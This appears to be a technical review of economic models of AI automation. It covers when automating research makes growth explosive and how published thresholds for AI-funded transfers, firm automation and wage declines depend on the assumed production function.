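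Bottlenecks outside production may also limit growth. Public activity on GitHub grew in 99% of the 184 economies that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examined, but those counts include abandoned projects and don't measure how much usable software people made. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found moderately more new apps but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. If users haven't found them, automating the rest of software production would give people more apps to choose from but no more time to find and use them.

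## When does automating research make growth explosive?

Automating research makes growth explosive if better technology raises output, and with it the capital available for research, enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. This can happen even if returns to capital diminish in both production and research. On the usual estimate for the whole economy, machines would have to do much of production as well as research. Estimates for computer chips and software are more favourable to explosive growth, but even there it can happen only if tasks that only people can do don't hold up research.

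### The feedback condition

Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with a fixed population in which

Y ∝ A·K^α and g ∝ A^(−β)·K^ξ.

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate. The exponents α and ξ measure how strongly production and research respond to capital, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. (In the first section, β was capital's exponent in production.)

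If people save a constant share of output, capital grows roughly in line with output. Then K ∝ A·K^α, which rearranges to K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the equation for research gives

g ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β).

Technology grows faster and faster if this exponent is positive, that is, if

ξ/(1−α) > β.

Suppose α is ⅓, ξ is 0.5 and β is 0.6. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26% and speeds up research by 41%, so returns to capital diminish in both equations. But if technology doubles, capital eventually rises 2.83-fold, which speeds up research by 68%. Ideas also become harder to find, which slows research by 34%. Overall, technology grows 11% faster than before the doubling, so the next doubling takes less time.

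Increasing returns therefore come from the feedback between technology and capital. Someone who measured either equation alone, with technology held fixed, would not find increasing returns.

The condition determines whether growth explodes, but not when. In the example, the exponent on A is 0.15. If technology initially grows at 1% a year, it first doubles after 66 years and becomes infinite in the model after 667. If it initially grows at 10% a year, it becomes infinite after 67 years. When the exponent is zero, growth is steady, and when it is negative, growth slows unless the population grows.

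### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

If machines do all research, ξ equals λ, the exponent on total research effort. The condition then becomes λ/β > 1−α, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's condition from the first section in different notation.

Economists usually estimate λ/β by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. This works if technology has grown at a steady rate, because the extra effort must then have just offset the growing difficulty of research. For example, semiconductor efficiency doubled about every 18 months for decades while the research workforce grew a fifth as fast, so λ/β is about 5.

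After technology doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes 2^(β/λ) times as much research effort.

| Estimate | λ/β | Research effort needed after technology doubles | Growth is explosive if α is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, Bloom and colleagues | ⅓ | 8 times | 67% |
| Whole economy, adjusted by Ekerdt and Wu | ⅗ | 3.2 times | 40% |
| Software | about 1 | 2 times | 0% |
| Semiconductors | 5 | 1.15 times | 0% |

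At α=⅓, capital rises 2.83-fold when technology doubles. This is far short of the eightfold rise needed under Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate, and slightly short of the 3.2-fold rise needed under Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu's. At α=⅔, capital rises eightfold, exactly enough under Bloom and colleagues' estimate. Suppose workers' tasks earn two thirds of income, and α rises because machines take over some of them. Machines then have to do more than half of those tasks to meet the condition under Bloom and colleagues' estimate, but only a tenth under Ekerdt and Wu's.

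Ekerdt and Wu's figure is higher because they adjust for the ability of researchers. As research employed a larger share of the population, the average researcher became less able, so effective research effort grew more slowly than the number of researchers. Counting researchers without this adjustment therefore understates how strongly technology responded to effort. Trammell and Korinek argue that the adjusted figure may suit AI better, since a developer can run many copies of its most capable model.

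The software estimate comes from a review by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who found that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown slightly more slowly. But researchers also used much more computing power. If software quality doubles in a year while research effort, including computing, quadruples, λ/β is only 0.5. The semiconductor estimate has a similar weakness, because some of the progress attributed to chip researchers may have come from other industries.

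We can't tell how soon an explosion would happen from the ratio alone. With α=⅓ and technology initially growing at 1% a year, the equations reach infinity after 222 years if λ and β are both 0.9, but after 2,000 years if both are 0.1, even though the ratio is 1 in each case. Trammell and Korinek note that the two parameters can't be separated using Bloom and colleagues' evidence.

AI could also change the parameters themselves. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, whereas a developer can build one larger system. That system might also consider combinations of ideas too big for a person to hold in mind. But research may depend on information that people and firms generate as they work, in which case millions of AI researchers could run out of useful data.

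### Automating research but not production

If machines do all research but capital and labour remain complements in production, extra machines can't raise output much without better technology, so output and capital grow only as fast as technology. Explosive growth then requires λ > β, a stricter condition that neither estimate for the whole economy meets.

Automating research still raises long-run growth if the population is growing. With population growth of 1% a year, automation raises technology growth from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if λ/β is ⅓, and from 0.6% to 1.5% if it is ⅗.

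The temporary effect could be larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. Nvidia's total computing capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. If λ/β is ⅓, a one-off tenfold increase in research effort would eventually make technology about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise be, after which growth would return to its old rate. Some of that research might also help to automate production, which would raise α and bring the economy closer to explosive growth.

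When machines can do everything in production, α is 1 and the condition holds for any positive ξ. If land and other natural resources keep a 5% share of production, α is at most 0.95, and at that value λ/β only has to exceed 0.05. So although a fixed supply of land eventually stops growth from saving alone, it may not stop growth from automated research unless resources are strong complements to everything else.

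### Feedback between several technologies

Chips, software and other technologies improve at very different rates, and each can speed up research into the others. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these effects as a network. For example, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaChip helps lay out new chips, which in turn run better AI systems.

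The network also includes the wider economy, because it pays for research. The cost of building a leading AI model has grown about tenfold every two years, and Davidson and colleagues calculate that at this rate a single model would cost more than 1% of US output in 2028. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long unless AI also raises output.

In their model, the amount of AI labour depends on the stock of chips, the quality of those chips and the quality of the software. AI does a fixed share of the tasks that people would otherwise do in each of four activities: producing goods (f_Y), software research (f_S), hardware research (f_H) and all other research (f_A). Growth is explosive if

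f_Y + r_S·f_S + r_H·f_H + (r_A/0.6)·f_A > 1,

where r is λ/β for each kind of research and 0.6 is labour's share of income. If software and hardware research aren't automated, this is the same as Trammell and Korinek's condition.

Davidson and colleagues set r_S to about 1, r_H to 5 and r_A to 0.32, which gives

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1.

Automating 1% of hardware research therefore counts as much as automating 5% of software research. Suppose AI does 20% of the tasks in hardware research and nothing elsewhere. If chip quality doubles, the amount of AI labour also doubles, and hardware research effort rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. According to the semiconductor estimate, this is exactly enough to keep chip quality growing at the same rate. If AI does more than 20% of the tasks, growth accelerates.

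| Activities that AI partly automates | Share automated in each for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Software research | About 100% |
| Hardware research | 20% |
| Software research and production | 50% |
| Software research, hardware research and production | 14% |
| All four | 13% |

The 13% threshold depends heavily on the hardware parameter, r_H. If r_H were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28%. The software parameter, r_S, matters much less. Estimates of r_S for several kinds of software, including chess engines and computer vision, range from 0.83 to 1.3, and the threshold stays between 12.8% and 13.6% across that range. A direct estimate of r_S for AI research gave 1.2 to 1.8, but AI research has grown too unevenly for the usual method to be reliable.

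The hardware estimate may not hold in the future either. Davidson and colleagues point out that the smallest features of chips may be near physical limits, and that chip research needs physical experiments that AI can't do without capable robots.

The long-run growth rate rises slowly at first as automation increases. Automating 8% of tasks in all four activities doubles it, and automating another 5 percentage points makes growth explosive. Actual growth may take a long time to reflect these long-run changes.

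A later version of the paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The simulated economy reaches infinite output within six years. With the January figures, the left-hand side of the condition would be about 1.33 in that case, well above 1.

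### What if the remaining tasks hold research back?

The 13% threshold assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1. Under this assumption, AI that does 20% of research tasks has the same proportional effect on research however abundant it becomes. If tasks are complements, its effect shrinks as people become the bottleneck.

The hardware calculation can also be done with complementary tasks. Because r_H is 5, growth accelerates only while a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by more than 0.2%. Let x be the amount of AI labour on each automated task, relative to human labour on each remaining task. With σ=0.5 and half of tasks automated, a 1% increase in AI labour raises research effort by 1/(1+x)%. This is 0.5% when x is 1 and falls to 0.2% when x is 4, so acceleration stops there. The table shows where it stops for other values.

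| Share of hardware research automated | Acceleration stops at x, σ=0.5 | σ=0.8 | σ=1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 256 | Never |
| 90% | 36 | 1.7 million | Never |
| 99% | 396 | 25 billion | Never |
| 100% | Never | Never | Never |

With σ=0.5 and half of tasks automated, growth would stop accelerating once chip quality had quadrupled, which takes three years at the historical pace of one doubling every 18 months. So when tasks are complementary, no fixed share of automated tasks below 100% produces a lasting explosion, although a high share can produce a long period of acceleration.

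In the later version of their paper, Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if people keep automating tasks quickly enough. Automating a constant share of the remaining research tasks each year isn't enough, because growth eventually becomes steady, as in the task model of production. For growth to keep accelerating, that share has to keep rising, or automation has to reach 100%.

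### Forecasts with complementary tasks

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model in which σ is 0.5 and automation does keep speeding up. It uses US data since 1950 to work out how automation has contributed to growth, then projects the pattern forward. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the production of goods, so automating one automates the other. New ideas make machines more productive, so it becomes worthwhile to automate more tasks, and this leads to more ideas.

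In the January 2026 version, growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output per person is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been at a constant growth rate, which amounts to about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year over two decades. In 2060, it is 19% higher.

One reason is that firms switch a task from people to machines when the costs are equal, so the switch itself saves nothing. The savings come later because, in the model, machines' productivity at a task grows about 5 percentage points a year faster than people's. Twenty years after the switch, the task costs a little over a third of what it would have cost with human labour. By then, most of the remaining costs are in tasks that people still do.

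Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run possibilities. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If people always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people become more productive. In the intermediate case, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth also explodes. Capital's share of income stays at about 37% in this case, so a stable capital share wouldn't rule out a future explosion in growth.

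Output per person is almost the same in all three cases for the first 75 years, so early data would be of little help in predicting how growth ends. The same was true in the earlier comparison of 99% and 100% automation.

In the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, the growth forecast depends heavily on which historical pattern AI follows. If AI follows the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer sector, where automation has been much faster, output becomes infinite around 2060.

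The historical measurements are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In the January version, machines' productivity in the private business sector grew at least 6.1 percentage points a year faster than people's, but halving ChatGPT's automation rate reduces that minimum to 1.2 points. The March version revises the minimum gap across sectors from about 5 points to 3.

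Despite these changes, much of the productivity growth after 1950 still depends on automating new tasks, though the estimated share varies. The March version suggests that 87% of that growth would have been lost if firms had automated no new tasks and only improved the machines in tasks that were already automated. With half of ChatGPT's automation rate, the January version still gives a loss of at least 45%.

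### Which assumptions separate the two models?

Most of the difference between the two models' results comes from the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson and colleagues' January model sets it to 1, so machines can drive explosive growth while people still do 87% of the tasks they do now. Jones and Tonetti set it to 0.5, so the tasks left to people limit output however good machines become. With this value, unlimited software would raise US output by only about 2%.

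Jones and Tonetti's assumptions about research are less pessimistic than their ratio of λ to β may suggest. They set λ to 1 and β to 3, which gives the usual ratio of ⅓, but in their model a 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 6.35% more productive. A 1% increase in research effort therefore eventually makes machines 2.1% more productive, which is between Davidson and colleagues' values of 1 for software and 5 for hardware. A more optimistic research equation would speed up the growth Jones and Tonetti forecast, but it would not remove the tasks done by humans.

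The models also differ in how they treat automation. Davidson and colleagues hold the automated share fixed and work out where the economy ends up, while Jones and Tonetti let the share rise gradually and calculate output at particular dates. Two of Jones and Tonetti's three January scenarios end in an explosion, so a 19% gain by 2060 is compatible with explosive growth later. It conflicts with the later simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which starts with software research fully automated and reaches a singularity within six years.

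The forecasts may therefore depend more on the pace of automation than on whether the economy passes a particular threshold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only once people have automated the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest. In his example, computers invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

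The effect of automating research may vary between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Software research might have few tasks that AI can't do, while a cancer treatment still has to be tested in patients. An average automation rate or a single value of σ for all research would hide that difference.

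### Can more researchers make up for limited computing?

Even if AI does all the thinking in software research, it still needs computing power for experiments. If extra researchers can't replace extra experiments, a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop an explosion driven by software alone.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two estimates of σ between computing and researchers, described earlier, that lead to opposite conclusions on this question. Suppose a developer has one unit of each input, with equal weights, and better software multiplies the number of AI researchers by 100 while computing for experiments stays the same. At σ=2.58, the estimate based on total research computing, effective research effort rises about 35-fold. If σ is close to zero, as the estimate based on experiments near the scale of the largest models suggests, effort barely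 rises. Even at σ=0.5, it only about doubles.

When the two inputs are substitutes, the feedback strengthens as the number of AI researchers grows. In the example, a 1% increase in researchers raises research effort by 0.5% initially and by 0.94% after their number has risen 100-fold. If λ/β for software is 1.3, growth starts to accelerate once the number of researchers has risen about sevenfold.

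A low σ is less of an obstacle if the economy can also build more chips. AI researchers run on chips too, so doubling the stock of chips allows twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments of a given size. Research effort therefore doubles whatever the value of σ, and Trammell and Korinek's condition applies with ξ=λ. This explosion would be slower than one that needed only better software, because it requires building factories and power stations.

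But experiments also get larger. If the largest models grow as fast as the stock of chips, the number of experiments a developer can run at that scale never rises. More chips would then relieve the bottleneck only if small experiments were a good guide to large models, and the two estimates differ on whether they are.

### Is there a limit to how fast research can go?

The models so far are semi-endogenous, which means that technology grows at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. The number of researchers has risen greatly over the past century while growth in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant. In these models, this happens because ideas have become harder to find.

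Fully endogenous growth models explain the same facts differently. In some of them, the growth rate of technology approaches a ceiling as research effort rises, perhaps because many experiments have to happen one after another. The economy may already be fairly close to that ceiling, in which case automating research would bring it closer but couldn't make growth explosive. Trammell and Korinek consider this possibility in their review, and add that better technology might raise the ceiling.

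Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that extra researchers help only if the work can be split into different tasks that people or machines do at the same time, and the results can be combined. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that do identical research produce no more knowledge than one. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would let the engineers test more changes at once.

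Research effort therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them in parallel. Suppose software research is fully automated, λ is 0.9, β is 0.6, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software quality, A.

| Number of researchers who can work usefully in parallel | Change in technology's growth rate when A doubles |
|---|---|
| Proportional to A | +23% |
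| Proportional to A^0.8 | +9% |
| Proportional to A^0.67 | About 0 |
| Fixed | −34% |

The ordinary feedback condition applies only to the first row. In the second row, growth still explodes, but later. In the third, the growth rate stays constant, though automation may have raised it. λ/β is 1.5 in every row, so evidence that software has improved faster than research effort is not enough to predict an explosion.

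Nobody has good estimates of how quickly developers are getting better at using researchers in parallel. Trammell suspects that the difficulty of working in parallel has rarely been the main limit on research, because methods of dividing and coordinating the work improved quickly enough that shortages of researchers and other resources usually mattered more. AI agents should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records immediately. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, then repeating the test with better coordination tools. This would separate the limits on parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

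In another group of fully endogenous models, competition limits growth. An inventor profits only until someone else develops something better. If inventions arrive faster and faster, each one is profitable for less time, and eventually nobody has a reason to pay for the next. Trammell and Korinek point out that capital is already the only input to research in many of these models, yet growth doesn't explode. In one such model, partly automating research slows growth.

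This objection depends on who makes the next discovery. A developer that expects to replace its own product loses less from rapid progress than one that expects a competitor to do so. Trammell notes that AI researchers, unlike human ones, presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and that in some growth models this would greatly speed up technological progress.

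## How much do published AI capability thresholds depend on the assumed function?

Published thresholds for AI capability depend heavily on the assumed production function. Three models illustrate this, with thresholds for how capable AI must be to fund a large public transfer, when a firm would replace its workers with AI, and when more AI lowers wages. Changing one assumption can remove the threshold, turn a gradual change into a sudden one, or restrict the threshold to the short run. The variations on each model are new calculations from the published equations, not results from the papers.

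### How capable must AI be to fund a public transfer?

In the 2026 revision of *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi considers a transfer worth 11% of US output, or about $12,000 a year for each adult. The money comes from the income of capital that does automated tasks. A fraction c of that income pays for running AI systems and keeping them safe, and the government captures a share Θ of the rest. If capital earns a share R of output, the government can afford the transfer when

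Θ(1−c)R ≥ 0.11.

Capability, γ, is meant to measure how productive AI is at tasks that machines can already do, with today's level set to 1. In Nayebi's model, capital's share of income is

R = (γb)^(1/σ) · (Aκ)^ρ,

where b is the share of tasks that capital does, A is general productivity and κ is the ratio of capital to yearly output. Combining the two expressions gives the lowest capability that can fund the transfer:

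γ* = (1/b) · (Aκ)^(1−σ) · [0.11/(Θ(1−c))]^σ.

Nayebi sets b to 42%, σ to 0.66 and c to 60%. A saving rate of 22% gives a κ of about 3.3, and A is about 1.07. For the United States, Nayebi uses the effective federal corporate tax rate of 14.5% as the public share, Θ, so AI has to be about 5.6 times as capable as today. If the government captured a third of the income instead, 3.2 times would be enough. Varying the operating costs gives US thresholds from 4.8 to 7.6, and varying σ gives 4.9 to 6.4.

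The expression in square brackets is the share of output that capital has to earn. Capital can't earn more than the whole of output, so this share has to stay below 100%. In most of Nayebi's examples, the share is 100% or more.

| Public capture, Θ | Published threshold | Share of output that capital must earn (new calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 9%, United Arab Emirates | 7.7 | 306% |
| 14.5%, United States | 5.6 | 190% |
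| 20.6%, Sweden | 4.4 | 133% |
| 29.7%, Japan | 3.5 | 93% |
| 33% | 3.2 | 83% |

With costs at 60%, no level of AI capability can fund the transfer unless the government captures at least 27.5% of the income. The current US rate is lower than that, so reaching the US threshold of 5.6 would not fund the transfer unless costs also fell below 24%.

The formula gives impossible shares because it keeps the capital–output ratio at 3.3 however capable AI becomes. Capital's share reaches 100% at a capability of about 3.65, and beyond that point the ratio can't stay at 3.3. Nayebi also shows that concentrated AI markets lower the threshold, because AI suppliers' profits add to the income the government can tax. Even then, at the US rate, profits and capital income together would still have to equal 190% of output.

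### More capability, less output

The thresholds in the last two rows are possible, but they have another problem. Nayebi adds γ to the production function of the task model:

Y = A·[(γb)^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With σ at 0.66, ρ is about −0.52. Raising γ makes the expression in brackets larger, and the negative outer exponent then makes output smaller. If capital and labour stay fixed, raising capability from 1 to 3.2 cuts output by 64%. If the capital–output ratio stays fixed, as the threshold formula assumes, capital shrinks along with output, and output per worker falls by 96%. The government could then pay 11% of this much smaller output to the public.

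This happens because γ appears only next to b, the share of tasks that machines do. A higher γ has the same effect as giving machines more tasks without taking any away from people. The same capital has to cover more tasks, all of which are needed, so output falls.

### What if capability multiplies capital directly?

A more natural way to represent better machines is to replace K with γK, so that a machine twice as capable does the work of two. Capital's share of income is then

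R = b^(1/σ) · (Aκγ)^ρ.

Output now rises with capability, but capital's share falls because ρ is negative. With Nayebi's numbers and a fixed capital–output ratio, the share is 14% today, 10% if capability doubles and 6% if it rises 5.6-fold. In the last case, output per worker is about 20% higher, but capital earns less in total because machine work is so much cheaper. The transfer requires a capital share of at least 83% even when the government captures a third, so no improvement in AI is enough.

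Nayebi's form avoids this result. The proof of a single threshold relies on capital's share rising with capability, and the exponent 1/σ on γ guarantees that it does for any value of σ.

The direct form may also describe automation poorly. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, point out that if technology only makes capital more productive, wages always rise, and labour's share rises too when σ is below 1. They find neither prediction appealing, and cite evidence that robots have reduced local employment and wages in the United States. They prefer to model automation as machines taking over tasks from people, which lowers labour's share at any σ.

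But Acemoglu and Restrepo treat better machines in already automated tasks as a separate case, which they call the deepening of automation and which is equivalent to multiplying capital directly. Nayebi describes capability in the same way, with the set of automated tasks held fixed. That description fits the form that has no threshold, but the published formula behaves more like an increase in the number of tasks.

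A threshold does exist if people automate more tasks in the usual way, so that b rises and 1−b falls. With γ at 1 and capital per worker at the level that Nayebi's numbers imply, capital's share reaches 83% when machines do about 87% of tasks, up from 42%, and output is about 3.7 times as high. The government could fund the transfer at that point if it captured a third of the income, but at the current US rate it couldn't do so even under full automation.

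Multiplying capital directly also gives a threshold if σ is above 1, though its value is very uncertain. At σ=1.25 and one-third capture, the threshold is 3.7 if Nayebi's other numbers stay the same, but capital then already earns 64% of income. If b is adjusted so that capital's share starts at 14%, the threshold is about 7,300.

### When does a firm replace its workers?

Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, studies an economy in which one firm is the only seller of goods and the only employer. The total amount of capital is fixed, and the firm can use it in two ways. The old technology, A₀K^α L^(1−α), needs workers. Automation produces AK without them, so A is output per unit of automated capital.

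If the firm moves one unit of capital from the old technology to automation, it gains A and loses the marginal product of capital in the old technology. It therefore starts to automate when

A > αA₀(L/K)^(1−α).

Barkan chooses the numbers so that the right-hand side is 1. There are 50 units of capital. Because α is ½, capital's marginal product times its quantity is half of output. That half is 50, so output starts at 100. The firm pays about 46 in wages.

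Nothing changes while A rises from 0 to 1. Between 1 and about 1.2, the firm moves all its capital to automation and dismisses all its workers, and output falls to about 60. The firm gives up 40 units of output to save 46 in wages, so its profit rises. Barkan notes that output falls by more than US output did during the Great Depression. He adds that the size of the fall depends on the parameters, and that some values produce no fall.

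Output returns to 100 only when A reaches 2. Adoption starts when automation matches the *marginal* product of capital in the old technology, but output recovers only when automation matches capital's *average* product there. The average product is twice the marginal product with α=½ and would be three times the marginal product with α=⅓, so the period of low output could last longer with the lower α.

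### What if automation isn't proportional to capital?

The sharp adoption threshold depends on the assumption that every unit of automated capital produces the same amount. Suppose instead that M units of automated capital produce

50A·(M/50)^θ.

When θ=1, this equals AM, as in Barkan's model. Automating all 50 units produces 50A for any θ, so A has the same meaning in each case.

When θ is below 1, the first unit of automated capital has an infinite marginal product, so the firm automates some of its capital at any A above zero and there is no adoption threshold. In practice, adoption may still rise sharply enough to look like a threshold. At θ=0.9, the firm automates only 0.03% of its capital when A is 0.5, but about 10% when A is 0.9.

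When θ is above 1, the first unit of automated capital produces almost nothing, so a small trial is never profitable and the firm has to compare keeping its existing business with making a large switch. At θ=1.5, the firm changes nothing until A reaches 1.08, then automates all its capital and dismisses all its workers at once. Output drops from 100 to 54, but the firm is no worse off because it previously had 54 left after paying wages.

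| θ | Automation starts | Lowest output | A at lowest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | At any A above 0 | 100, so no fall | – |
| 0.9 | At any A above 0 | 66 | 1.32 |
| 1, Barkan's model | When A passes 1 | 60 | 1.19 |
| 1.5 | At A=1.08, all at once | 54 | 1.08 |

The drop in output is less sensitive to θ than the adoption threshold is. It shrinks as θ falls, but disappears only when θ is below about 0.58. In that range, automation has such strongly diminishing returns that the firm keeps many of its workers until A is much higher.

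If larger training runs give AI increasing returns, θ may be above 1 and the switch may be more abrupt than in Barkan's version. If automated production also needs something scarce, such as land or electricity, θ may be below 1 and the switch may be more gradual.

### Can output fall when firms compete?

*AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* (Barkan, 2025) shows that output can fall without a market failure such as monopoly, which Barkan first thought was necessary. In this version, firms pay capital and labour their marginal products. The condition for adopting automation is the same as before, but the fall now comes from people's decisions about work.

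Once firms use automation, every unit of capital earns A, because otherwise its owner would move it to the other technology. Workers in the old technology are left with less capital. With α=½, the wage becomes

A₀²/(4A),

so it falls as automation improves. People work less at lower wages, and stop entirely when the wage reaches a minimum that Barkan calls the reservation wage. They might stop because the wage no longer covers their needs, because they prefer to live on savings or benefits, or because the law forbids lower pay.

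With the simplest parameters, firms adopt automation when A passes 0.21. Output then falls 40%, from 0.41 to 0.25, and starts to recover when the last worker leaves at A=0.25. Barkan considers it somewhat more plausible that people initially work half the hours they could, in which case output falls only 8%. It is lowest when A is about 1.4 times the adoption threshold, and has fully recovered by the time the last worker leaves.

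If people worked the same hours at any wage, output wouldn't fall. Firms could keep using the old technology, so a new option can't reduce the most they can produce from a given amount of capital and labour. In the competitive model, the production function therefore determines the adoption threshold, but output falls because labour supply responds to the wage.

With θ below 1, the adoption threshold disappears here, as it does for the monopolist. But here θ can't simply be set above 1, because increasing returns are incompatible with competitive prices.

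A reader's comment on the post questions two other assumptions. The commenter notes that the capital stock is fixed, so the result is most relevant if AI improves very quickly. The commenter also suggests that people who expect AI to take their jobs may work more, not less, to save while their labour is still worth something. Barkan accepts that this could happen but replies that people will stop working if wages fall below what they need to live on.

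Capital growth could offset the fall in output. With the simplest parameters, about 66% more capital would restore the original output at A=0.25. The extra capital wouldn't bring the workers back, because the wage no longer depends on the amount of capital once firms use automation.

The same reader suggests adding land to both technologies, so that automation has diminishing returns to capital. This differs from the case of θ below 1 because firms can also move land between the technologies. A firm can then start automating with a little land and a little capital. If land has the same exponent in both technologies, as the reader proposes, the condition for adoption is the same as in Barkan's original model. The threshold disappears only if some land is reserved for automation from the start.

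### When does more AI lower wages?

Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, separates AI capital from physical capital such as buildings and ordinary machinery. The paper's main subject is how AI and longer lives affect saving, fertility and the return to capital, but it also contains a threshold for wages. The production function is

Y = K^α G^(1−α), with G = [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^(1/ρ),

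where K is physical capital, H is hours of human work, a is AI capital and φ is its productivity. Here σ measures how easily AI capital replaces labour, not how easily capital in general does.

G can be thought of as the combined workforce of people and AI. With physical capital and human hours fixed, the wage is proportional to

G^(1/σ − α).

More AI capital raises G, which affects the wage in two ways. It makes human work scarcer relative to AI, which raises the wage, and does so more strongly when AI is a poor replacement for people (the 1/σ in the exponent). It also spreads the same buildings and machinery across a larger combined workforce, which lowers the wage (the α). The two effects cancel when σ = 1/α. Wabenga Yango sets α to 0.33, so the net effect on the wage changes sign at a σ of about 3.03.

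Labour's *share* of income has a lower threshold: more AI capital reduces it whenever σ is above 1. With σ between 1 and 3.03, wages therefore rise while labour's share falls. In the main calibration, σ is 2 and AI accounts for about a fifth of the combined income of labour and AI capital. A 10% increase in AI capital then raises output by 1.38% and wages by 0.35%.

Wabenga Yango also simulates an improvement in AI productivity for values of σ from 1.5 to 10. Wages rise when σ is low, barely change when it is near 3.03 and fall when it is higher. The fall is largest at intermediate values and fades as AI becomes a perfect substitute for people. Output rises at first in every case.

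### A short-run threshold

The threshold exists because physical capital is fixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that in a model with only two inputs and constant returns to scale, making capital more productive or more abundant always raises wages. Wages can fall in Wabenga Yango's model because a third input becomes crowded.

More AI raises the return on buildings and machinery, and over time investors can respond by building more. If they keep investing until the return falls back to its original level, this physical capital grows in step with the combined workforce and the crowding disappears. A 1% increase in AI capital then raises wages by a percentage equal to AI's share of labour-and-AI income divided by σ, which is positive however high σ is. The table keeps AI's share at 20.6%, as in the main calibration.

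| σ | Wage change from 10% more AI capital, physical capital fixed | After physical capital adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +0.69% | +1.37% |
| 2 | +0.35% | +1.03% |
| 3.03 | 0 | +0.68% |
| 5 | −0.27% | +0.41% |
| 10 | −0.47% | +0.21% |
| Perfect substitutes | −0.68% | 0 |

The 3.03 threshold therefore applies to the years before physical capital catches up. Wages could do worse than the middle column at first, because in Wabenga Yango's simulations people pay for AI partly by investing less in physical capital. They could do worse for much longer if the crowded input were land, because people can't build more of it.

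### How general is the 3.03?

Wabenga Yango tests the threshold by letting the elasticity between physical capital and the combined workforce, σₒ, differ from 1. The wage effect then changes sign at

σ = σₒ/s,

where s is physical capital's share of income. With s at 0.33, the threshold is 2.42 if σₒ is 0.8, and 3.64 if it is 1.2. AI has to be about three times as good a substitute for people as physical capital is for the combined workforce before it lowers wages.

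Wabenga Yango calls σ=2 a conservative choice because most estimates of substitution between capital and labour are much lower. But those estimates mainly concern ordinary capital, so they may be better evidence about σₒ than about σ. If σₒ is 0.5, the threshold is about 1.5, and AI with a σ of 2 lowers wages while physical capital is fixed. If both elasticities are 0.5, wages rise. The evidence therefore supports rising wages only if AI replaces people about as well as earlier capital did, which is the main point in dispute.

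The paper also compares three production functions from other work on automation. If AI and labour are perfect substitutes, wages fall. If AI multiplies the productivity of each worker, as in

Y = K^α (φaH)^(1−α),

wages rise whatever the parameters. This last function is an unusual choice, though. Doubling physical capital, AI capital and labour multiplies output by 2^(2−α), or about 3.2, so it has strongly increasing returns to scale. It also makes labour essential, which rules out full automation from the start.

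The third comparison is with task models, which Wabenga Yango treats as a version of the same function, with the share of automated tasks determining σ. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, however, automation changes the weights on capital and labour, not σ, so wages can fall at a much lower σ. In one of their examples, σ is 0.7 and people and machines are equally productive at every task. Automating further tasks then lowers wages whenever capital is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output, because the saving from automating each task is too small to make up for the work that people lose. US capital is worth about 3 years of output.

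Another way of estimating the function also gives a lower threshold. DeCanio's *Robots and humans* (2016) uses Houthakker's method to build an economy-wide production function from the spread of productivity, without measuring capital. With US data, more robots lower wages if the elasticity between human and robot labour is above about 1.9, and the threshold for manufacturing is lower. Wabenga Yango's main value of 2 is below the 3.03 threshold but just above DeCanio's, so the same assumption about AI implies that wages rise under one function and fall under the other.
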